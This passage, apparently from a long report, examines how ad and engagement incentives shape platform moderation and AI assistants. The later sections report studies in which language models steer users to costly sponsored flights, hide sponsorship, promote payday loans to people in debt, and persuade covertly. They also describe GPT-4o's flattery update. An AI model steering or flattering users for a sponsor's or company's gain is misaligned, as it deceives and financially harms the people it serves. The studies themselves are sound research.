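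X appealed. In July it settled with the federation, which promised never to restart GARM or anything similar, according to TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026). The appeal against the brands continued, and MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice sided with X in August. The brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. They argue that X simply lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

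The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, has meanwhile restricted the agencies that buy ads for brands. In April 2026 it accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding from 2018 onwards to impose common brand safety standards. UPI reported that the agencies accepted orders barring such agreements without admitting wrongdoing. After a later order against Havas, the FTC's orders covered all six of the largest agencies.

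Individual advertisers can still leave a platform, and the FTC says its orders preserve that choice. But one advertiser's departure rarely matters much to a large platform. The orders and the end of GARM make it harder for advertisers to apply pressure together, even though X has so far lost in court.

### Meta loosens its rules

Meta earns about 98% of its revenue from ads. In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, it ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. It also greatly reduced automated detection and demotion of harmful posts, as Blackwell describes, and allowed some insults about gay and transgender people that its rules had banned. Zuckerberg said the old system had removed too many innocent posts and accepted that Meta would now "catch less bad stuff".

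Advertisers largely stayed. Meta's finance chief told investors later that month that the company had seen no noticeable effect on ad spending. Ad revenue rose 16% year over year in the first quarter and about 22% for full-year 2025. Some advertisers may have disliked the changes but stayed because they found no other way to reach so many people, and the suit against GARM had made joint protest risky.

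The effect on users is harder to establish, since the most detailed figures come from Meta. It reported about half as many mistaken removals in the United States in early 2025 as in the previous quarter, along with small increases in bullying and violent content. Meta's motive is also uncertain. Fewer mistaken removals please users, but the timing suggests that Meta also wanted better relations with the new administration. If advertisers were going to stay anyway, the change did not have to raise revenue to be worthwhile for Meta.

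### When users pay

OnlyFans keeps 20% of what fans pay creators, many of whom sell sexual photos and videos. These payments reach the company through banks and card networks. On 19 August 2021, OnlyFans announced that it would ban sexually explicit content starting in October. Six days later it dropped the plan and said that it had secured the assurances it needed.

Tim Stokely, then chief executive of OnlyFans, told the Financial Times that banks had caused the company's ban on sexually explicit content by refusing to handle its business. Stokely was an interested party, and the company faced other pressures. Journalists had reported that OnlyFans was struggling to find investors, and the BBC was investigating how it treated accounts that posted illegal content. Mastercard was about to require adult sites to check the age and consent of people in videos, although Stokely denied that this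 had influenced the decision. Creators protested against the ban, and losing them would have cost OnlyFans most of its income.

The planned ban would have removed legal work by consenting adults, so the banks' pressure was not aimed narrowly at harm. Payment firms had a more useful effect on Pornhub in December 2020. After The New York Times described videos of rape and child abuse on the site, Mastercard and Visa stopped processing its payments, and Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. A few payment firms can have more influence than a thousand advertisers because a site that sells to the public can hardly operate without payment services.

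Substack, a newsletter company, takes 10% of subscription payments. In November 2023 The Atlantic found overt Nazi symbols on at least 16 Substack newsletters, some of which charged for subscriptions. More than 200 Substack writers signed a protest letter, while others publicly supported the company's light moderation. Hamish McKenzie, a Substack co-founder, replied that the company disliked Nazis too but would not cut off their income, because he thought doing so would make the problem worse.

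In January 2024, Substack removed five publications for inciting violence after the technology newsletter Platformer reported several to it. The five had about 100 active readers in total and no paying subscribers, so Substack lost no subscription revenue by removing them. Platformer left Substack anyway, as did some other writers. Substack's paid subscriptions still grew from about 3 million in early 2024 to 5 million in March 2025.

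Substack resembles the lightly moderated subscription network in the model by Liu and colleagues, but the mechanism is different. Readers mostly receive newsletters they have chosen, so an extremist newsletter does little to spoil anyone else's reading. The writers who objected were worried about sharing a platform with extremists and helping to fund them. Many could not easily leave without losing some of their income, which weakened their threat to do so.

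### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

The cases do not isolate the effect of harmful content on revenue, because other things changed at the same time. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, isolated part of that effect in an experiment with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They recruited people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, and asked them to install a browser extension without telling them exactly what it was for.

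For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. Then, for six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen users, while the other 351 saw everything. A classifier scored each text from 0 to 1, estimating the share of human raters who would call it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, usually in less than a second and without notifying the user. Average toxicity on the treated users' screens fell by 73%.

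| Effect of hiding toxic text | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (9.2%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (6.8%) |
| Visits per day | No clear change | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Ads per day | −2.3 (27%) | −0.5 (6%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | Not reported |

People were offered fewer ads because they used the sites less. The extension hid very few ads, and the researchers counted those as well. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that Facebook and Twitter lost about $440 of ad revenue across all users during the six weeks, on the order of a dollar per person. The Facebook figure is less certain because the researchers used a language model to identify ads there from the text of posts, and the model missed about a tenth of them in a small test.

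Treated users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, almost as much time as they stopped spending on Facebook and YouTube. A platform that removes toxic posts may therefore lose users' time to a rival that leaves them up. The extension never hid users' own posts, yet these also became less toxic, which suggests that toxicity is contagious. Calmer posts benefit other people, but they do not necessarily earn the platform anything.

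The result may not contradict the idea that platforms remove posts to gain readers. In the model by Liu and colleagues, the gain comes from people who had stayed away, whereas the experiment changed the site only for existing users who had installed an extension. It also lasted just six weeks, and someone who finds a site unpleasant might take longer than that to leave. The experiment covered only desktop browsers and hid only text.

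Higher ad prices could in principle make up for the lost views. Facebook would have to charge about 37% more per ad to offset a 27% fall in views, and Twitter about 6% more to offset its smaller loss. The experiment did not test whether advertisers would pay this. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspect that advertisers react only weakly to toxicity, since the price of a thousand ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023 but rose to $2.23 in 2024. Revenue figures disclosed later weaken this argument, because X's ad revenue fell by about a quarter in 2024 even as the recorded price more than tripled. Price alone is therefore a poor measure of how many advertisers had come back.

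People can use a site more without enjoying it more. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Yet there were signs that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than neutral ones. Profanity had no such effect, and people found profane posts more entertaining than similar clean ones. In a related theoretical paper, *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) argue that an ad-funded platform can profit from content that harms its users if that content keeps them on the site.

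In a much larger experiment, with 8 million users in India, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed of a TikTok-like app with random posts. Users' exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but their use of the app fell by 35%. The drop in toxicity can explain only part of the drop in use, because random posts are also less interesting in other ways.

A gentler change may lose a platform less revenue. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study on the social network Bluesky that compared a feed ranked by engagement with two alternatives, one of them chronological. Both alternatives showed people less contentious content, and people still enjoyed using the platform. A company paid per ad view would also want to know whether they spent as much time on it.

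### Growth and the people who moderate

Blackwell held six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people who worked on or studied content moderation. They described a similar conflict inside companies, whose "growth at all costs" approach was often at odds with users' safety. They said company leaders were reluctant to spend money on moderation and preferred launching new products to fixing the risks of existing ones. They also said safety teams had to support constant expansion with limited resources, and that many people burned out or left.

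Only 12 of the 33 participants worked for major technology companies at the time, and many of the others were academics. Blackwell, who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, first approached people she already knew, partly because employees risk their jobs by speaking to researchers. People who work on moderation are also likely to think it deserves more money. The workshops are good evidence of how some experienced staff saw their employers' priorities, but they cannot show how common those priorities were or how much harm resulted.

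The participants' complaint was also about growth in general. A subscription company that wants to expand quickly could neglect safety for the same reason. The workshops did not compare companies with different revenue models.

### Which harms advertisers noticed

Of these cases, YouTube is the clearest example of advertisers changing a platform's rules. The harm was easy to show with a screenshot of a brand's ad on an extremist video, and YouTube could fix the brand's problem cheaply by moving the ad. Advertisers had much less influence over a platform with millions of small customers or an owner willing to accept the losses, and in 2025 few tried to influence Meta at all.

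Advertisers also paid less attention to harm that happened away from their ads. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence in Myanmar, yet no boycott on the scale of the 2020 campaign followed. Facebook earned little ad revenue in Myanmar, and brands advertising in London or New York ran no risk of their ads appearing beside those posts.

Advertiser pressure is weakest against fraud in the ads themselves, because the fraudsters are paying customers. In November 2025, a Reuters investigation described internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. According to another document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in early 2025 was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than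 0.15% of its revenue. Meta said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

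## How advertising affects answers, refusals and moderation

An ad in ChatGPT, unlike one on YouTube or Facebook, appears beside text written by OpenAI's own model, so advertising could affect what the assistant says as well as what OpenAI chooses to moderate. The effect depends largely on whether the model is given information about the ad before it writes the answer.

### How an ad reaches a ChatGPT user

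*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets a user's intent over several turns. For example, if someone asks ChatGPT how to train for her first half marathon, and two messages later mentions that she will be running on forest trails all winter, the model could infer that she may want trail shoes, even though neither message asks about shoes.

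EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI selects ads for ChatGPT. The ad system finds ads that might fit by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers representing its meaning). A language model then reads the chat and proposes candidates. Other software checks whether each candidate is eligible and relevant, whether people are likely to engage with it, and whether the advertiser has budget left. An auction chooses the ad and sets the price, and a last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A separate model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

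OpenAI calls its ad auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". Advertisers set the most they will pay per click or per thousand views, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 per click. In the usual version of such an auction, an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. In an invented example, a shoe shop bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, and a car maker bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4. The shop wins by 2.7 to 2.0 and pays 2.0/0.9, or about $2.22 a click. The system therefore has to understand the conversation well, because a better reading of what the user wants lets OpenAI show ads that more people click.

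In ChatGPT, ads are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot alter answers, and that ChatGPT cannot see an ad unless the user shares it. AI Beat (2026) describes an analysis of browser traffic which found that ads arrive in the same data stream as the answer. This shows how the ads are delivered, but it doesn't rule out that they run on separate systems.

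On this account, the ad system reads the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, but the chat model receives no information about the ads. If the user has personalisation switched on, the ad system may also use past chats and memories. Outsiders cannot verify much of this, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot check whether an answer favours a product.

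Even if the chat model is strictly separated from the ad system and has no access to ads, OpenAI would earn more if the model leaned towards suggesting purchases. If ChatGPT tells the runner that her old shoes will do, she is probably less likely to click on a shoe ad than if it compares three new pairs. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it trains the chat model on ad clicks, but separating the two systems would not by itself prevent such training.

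### Three designs for advertising in an assistant

A company that wants ad money from an assistant can add a labelled ad to an answer that the ad did not influence, as OpenAI says it does. It can also list sponsored items first while describing them neutrally, as many shopping sites do. Or it can tell the model to promote the sponsors in its own words.

The experiments described below test sponsored ranking and promotion by the model. They don't test labelled ads placed under an independent answer, which is the design ChatGPT uses, so they don't measure how much its current ads sway users. They show what could happen if OpenAI or a competitor abandoned that design. They apply more directly to downstream firms, such as travel sites, that write their assistants' instructions themselves.

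OpenAI has begun testing a format closer to promotion by a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business. The user chooses to talk to the advertiser, and the agent is separate from ChatGPT's ordinary answers, but a business is unlikely to sponsor an agent that recommends its competitors. OpenAI has also said that it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could cover a wide range of designs.

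### Models asked to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models from seven families handle instructions to promote sponsors. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking site. Its system prompt (a company's instructions to the model, which users normally don't see) named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favour them. One version read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines".

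A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai. The model could choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Since the expensive flight offered the customer almost nothing extra, the sponsorship is the obvious explanation.

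The prompts also described the customer, for example as a neurosurgeon or as a fast food worker with an unpredictable schedule. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Letting models reason before they answered increased sponsored recommendations to well-off customers by 17.5 points, while the apparent fall for poorer customers was within the margin of error. Well-off customers can more easily afford an extra $700, but they don't get anything for it.

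To separate the customer's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the site would earn. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β(*d*/*w*) + γ*K*,

where *d* is the extra price of the sponsored flight, *w* the customer's wealth and *K* the commission in dollars. α captures the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the customer's loss and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. Most models responded to the customer's loss, but their response to the commission was much less consistent.

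This suggests that the models were following a request to favour certain airlines rather than working out how to make money for the company. They favoured those airlines less when the customer seemed unable to pay. The size of the commission would then matter mainly to whoever decides whether to put such a request in the system prompt.

Company instructions can also protect customers, though not reliably. Most models recommended the sponsor less often when the system prompt told them to act only in the customer's interest. However, almost any added instruction about whose interests to serve made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsor more often. Even when told to serve only the customer, these two models often recommended the sponsor over 90% of the time.

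### Disclosure and harmful loans

In another test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but Grok nearly always described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had asked for, even though it cost more.

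Across all the models, 65% of replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not say it was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight more highly, but it left out the sponsorship in at least 95% of replies that mentioned the flight. This omission is easier to fix than a bad recommendation, because the system prompts did not ask for disclosure and a real booking site could add a label outside the model's text.

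Wu and colleagues also tested whether a sponsor would make a model less helpful at its main task. They gave the models maths problems along with instructions to promote paid study services when this would benefit the user. Every model still tried to solve every problem. Some then advertised a service the student no longer needed. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%.

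The most worrying results came from a test in which a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of replies. The nine other models recommended them in more than 60%, and two reached 100% when they used little or no reasoning.

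Most models still included the lenders, although that condition gave them an easy reason not to. Refusal training usually teaches a model to recognise harmful requests from users, but here the user's request was harmless and the harm came from the company's instructions.

These tests put 2025 models in artificial situations, and newer models may do better. The paper also gives conflicting figures for some models, so the averages are more reliable than any single percentage. Still, every model received the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the large differences between models. A developer's training evidently affects how far a model will go for an advertiser.

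### A replication, and a defence for users

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with openly available weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. All ten open models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off.

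The replication also supports the finding about commissions. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight by only a few percentage points. The model recommended that flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the customer had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the customer had $200,000.

But the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad finding that models favour sponsors. In both studies, another language model judged many of the replies. When Maier and colleagues first gave their judge too little room to finish its reasoning, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. The choice of judge could also move the rate from 47% to 71% on the same 1,000 replies. Judges differed even more on disclosure, with one finding hidden sponsorship in 33% of replies and another in only 5%.

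To help customers resist sponsored recommendations, Maier and colleagues then added a request of at most thirty tokens to the customer's message, asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% among the open models and to zero among the OpenAI models. On GPT-4o, this worked better than a system prompt instruction to serve only the customer, which reduced the rate from 45% to 26%.

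The paper's title makes the remedy sound simpler than it is, because the message that worked also told the model how to choose. Someone who asks for the cheapest acceptable flight has already made much of the decision. Such a rule is harder to write for a mattress or a therapist, where price is only one consideration. The remedy also depends on the user suspecting that the advice may be biased.

Maier and colleagues tried these messages only on flights. They argue that a table would not help someone in financial distress who is offered a payday loan, since that person is in no position to compare offers. This is plausible, though they did not test it. Without any such defence, the open models promoted payday lenders in 95.8% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

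Those loan figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers classed any reply containing certain names or phrases, including "payday loan", as promotion, so they also counted warnings against payday loans. They checked 30 replies and estimated that this error affected fewer than 2% of cases. A sample of 30 is too small to show that, because even if none of the 30 had this error, the true rate could be close to 10%. Correcting for this error would still leave most of the models promoting the loans most of the time.

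### How shoppers responded

A model's recommendation does harm only if somebody follows it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people do. They had 2,012 frequent eBook readers browse a real catalogue and pick a book to receive, having secretly chosen a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and the others talked to an assistant based on one of five leading models.

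| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
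| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Random choice would have produced about 20% sponsored choices. Ranking sponsored books first in the chat therefore had a small effect, and the difference from the search page was not statistically significant. Telling the model to persuade had a large effect, raising the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over the same assistant without the instruction. Qiu and Mei define this difference as commercial influence. The five models did not differ significantly.

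Warnings and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. So a company that lets its model promote products cannot assume that labelling the promotion will make it harmless. The result applies less to ChatGPT, which labels ads shown separately from its answers. The answers themselves are unlabelled because, according to OpenAI, sponsors do not influence them.

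The detection score is the average share of the products a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias was given a zero, and most participants scored zero. When the model used persuasion without labels, only 22.3% noticed any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to notice but roughly halved its effect above chance. A company would therefore lose sales by being subtle, which may limit how well it can hide strong persuasion.

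Participants could also exchange their book for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people valued the books they had been persuaded to choose. Most of them stuck with their decision even after learning which books were sponsored.

This null result offers only limited reassurance. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others and cost participants nothing extra. Real sponsors choose to advertise, and some will pay for promotion because their product is overpriced or hard to sell. The choice between a book and $1 could also miss a modest loss of value. The experiment shows that a model can steer people from one product to a similar one, but not how satisfied they would be with a flight at twice the price.

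### Influence through the questions an assistant asks

OpenAI's promise covers the answer, but an assistant can also steer people before it answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested a shopping assistant that asks one question and passes the reply to a separate recommender, which has no information about which product is sponsored.

An assistant can steer a shopper towards a sponsored product by its choice of question, even if every other step is honest. For example, two pairs of headphones may have equally good batteries, while the sponsored pair is more comfortable and the other sounds much better. If the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, a shopper who cares most about sound may truthfully say comfort, and the assistant will then recommend the sponsored pair.

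In 40 simulated cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. The share rose to 70% when Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's. It stayed at 40% when Li told the assistant only to remain helpful and that the platform would benefit from one product.

The study used simulated shoppers and invented products, so the size of the effect means little for real shopping. The null result for the mild instruction is still useful to compare with Wu and colleagues' findings. Their prompts asked the model to favour sponsors, while Li's mild instruction only mentioned that the platform had an interest. Models may respond much more readily to a request for favouritism than to being told that somebody would profit from it, but this is a guess because the two studies used different models and tasks.

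A company that wants to keep ads from influencing its assistant's advice has to keep the two separate throughout the conversation. A test that only checks whether the final recommendation fits the user's stated preferences would miss this kind of influence. Li had another model judge 20 of the steered conversations, and it rated the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all of them.

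### Topics and users closed to ads

Advertising also requires a company to decide which conversations should have no ads. OpenAI says it does not place ads near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. It bans political ads and shows no ads in Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not remember. Health and financial companies can advertise if they meet stricter conditions, but not beside a conversation about someone's own health.

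Software has to recognise that a conversation is about depression before it can keep ads out of it. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI a reason to classify very personal conversations even when nobody has broken a rule, although advertisers never see the conversations.

How a company defines the sensitive topics where it won't show ads also affects its revenue. A question about losing weight could count as personal health or as an interest in fitness, and the company can show an ad only if it counts as fitness. A company paid by advertisers therefore has an incentive to define sensitive topics narrowly, which a company that sells only subscriptions doesn't have.

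When a conversation carries no ads, the ad revenue from each message, *a* in the profit formula, is zero, but the company still pays for computing and moderation. A long conversation with a lonely or frightened person on the free plan then costs the company money, as it would on a free tier without ads. This weakens the incentive to prolong such conversations. It could also tempt a company to cut them short or use a cheaper model for them, although the user might then leave, and the company would lose the ad revenue from their other conversations.

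OpenAI shows no ads to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Because people can lie about their age, OpenAI also uses age prediction where it is available, based on the age they give, how long the account has existed, when and how they use ChatGPT, and the general topics they discuss. Advertising is not the only reason for age prediction, which OpenAI announced in September 2025, before it sold ads, as a way to give teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT.

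OpenAI's page on ads gives no error rates, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would then show ads to 10 minors and withhold them from 45 adults. OpenAI could identify more minors by treating more uncertain cases as under 18, but it would lose ad revenue from both those minors and the additional adults it misjudged. Ads therefore give OpenAI a financial incentive to treat users whose age is uncertain as adults, unless lawsuits, regulators or advertisers make showing ads to minors expensive.

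If the system uses the same age prediction to decide who sees ads and which safety rules apply, a 15-year-old it mistakes for an adult would see ads and also get the less restricted assistant.

### What brand safety pays for

Advertisers want to know what their ads appear beside, and OpenAI has started to sell them more control over their ads' placement. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced new ways to assess brand suitability, or how well a setting fits a particular brand. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's software judges whether a conversation is appropriate for ads and tries to keep them away from people who are emotionally vulnerable. Some advertisers can also list Negative Phrases, which further restrict where their ads appear.

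OpenAI is testing independent checks with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), two companies that measure the quality of ad placements. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, writes that a small group of advertisers now receives IAS's reports, and that they previously relied mainly on OpenAI's own rules for assurance. IAS has not explained how it measures the conversations. OpenAI says it keeps conversations private from advertisers, so the checks may have to rely on data that OpenAI selects.

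Keeping ads away from harmful conversations does not require ChatGPT to refuse anything. Suppose a user asks for a forged letter from a bank, and a real bank's ad is about to appear below the answer. If the software removes the ad, the bank avoids embarrassment whether or not ChatGPT writes the letter, but the person the letter would deceive is protected only if ChatGPT refuses. An advertiser may therefore be willing to pay for accurate classification of conversations without caring how ChatGPT responds to the harmful ones.

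The available products fit this argument. IAS says its reports help advertisers check whether placements meet their standards, compare ChatGPT with other places to advertise, and track quality over time. Negative Phrases also affect the ad but not the answer. In 2017, YouTube similarly removed ads from many videos but kept the videos online.

Advertisers' behaviour also provides some weak evidence. The number of advertisers grew more than fivefold between late August and October 2026, despite lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths. But OpenAI was opening its ad business to many more countries at the time, so the total could have grown quickly even if the lawsuits had kept some brands away.

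Many advertisers, however, left X entirely after its moderation changed, even though they could have asked for better placement of their ads. Brands may react similarly if an assistant becomes notorious for helping people do harm. Companies that sell ads in their assistants would then have a financial reason to make them refuse, but mainly in the kinds of cases that reach the news.

Brand safety could also help users indirectly. Once a company has paid for software that recognises an emotionally vulnerable person, passing that result to the chat model would cost little more, and the model could then answer more carefully or suggest help. Advertisers would in effect be paying for part of the safety work. But OpenAI keeps its advertising models and code separate from the system that writes answers, and a strict separation would also block this signal. A company could preserve the signal by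 running one safety classifier for both systems and letting no information about advertisers reach the chat model.

The ads need moderation too. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can now use software from two outside companies to bid for space that would otherwise stay empty. OpenAI may therefore have many more advertisers to vet and, like Meta, it loses a paying customer when it rejects a doubtful one.

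Payday loans would be a hard test of these safeguards. OpenAI accepts some financial advertisers and does not list money trouble as a sensitive topic. Its software might still classify a desperate borrower as emotionally vulnerable and withhold the ad. If it did not, ChatGPT could advise the borrower against expensive loans while an ad for one appeared below.

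## How engagement targets enter training and product decisions

A company can want people to use its assistant more even if the assistant carries no ads. In April 2025, more than nine months before ChatGPT carried its first ad, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Accounts of the episode by OpenAI and The New York Times show in unusual detail how a business target can affect a model's answers.

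### From a target to an answer

Developers have to express a goal such as getting people to come back as a number before a system can optimize for it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) does this for Pinterest's recommendations. The reward is 1 if a user returns or stays active within a set time and 0 otherwise, and the ideal system maximizes the total reward over the long run.

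Meta uses two measures of engagement with the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "breadth", which is how regularly people use the characters, and "depth", which is how much they are used by people who use them at all. Meta runs an A/B test to find out whether a new model raises these numbers. It typically gives the new model to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, and compares the two groups over a week.

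The test can show that people used the new model more, but not which answers made the difference. Training needs a score for each answer, so companies build a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They show people pairs of answers to the same message and ask them to choose. In the standard method, which Meta also uses, the reward model learns scores that make these choices as likely as possible. If *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's, the probability that someone prefers the first is

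1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the assistant answers many messages, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the assistant to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If flattering answers score slightly higher on average, repeating this process many times makes flattery more common, even though nobody asked for it.

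Finally, the company decides whether to release the result, and engagement can influence that decision even if it played no part in training. A company that builds ten versions and releases the one users return to most often is selecting for whatever brought them back.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

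OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

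The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' impressions. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

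OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Previously, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A model that harmed a well-meaning person by agreeing with her could pass them. The promise formally covers such harm, but OpenAI still decides for itself how much flattery is too much.

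OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is hard to do. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that companies should offer a mode optimised for users' long-term well-being, points out that the outcomes that matter arrive late and that companies rarely observe them. If someone asks whether to confront her sister about a debt, the advice may prove good or bad six months later, after hundreds of other conversations and events. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and applies to one answer, so training tends to rely on it.

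### The New York Times investigation

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that in early 2023 OpenAI began to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important metric.

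OpenAI engineers built many candidates for the April update to ChatGPT and put a handful through A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH praised users too much and did too much to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it.

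The two accounts agree on the main cause, since the employees also traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. They differ on some points that matter for judging OpenAI:

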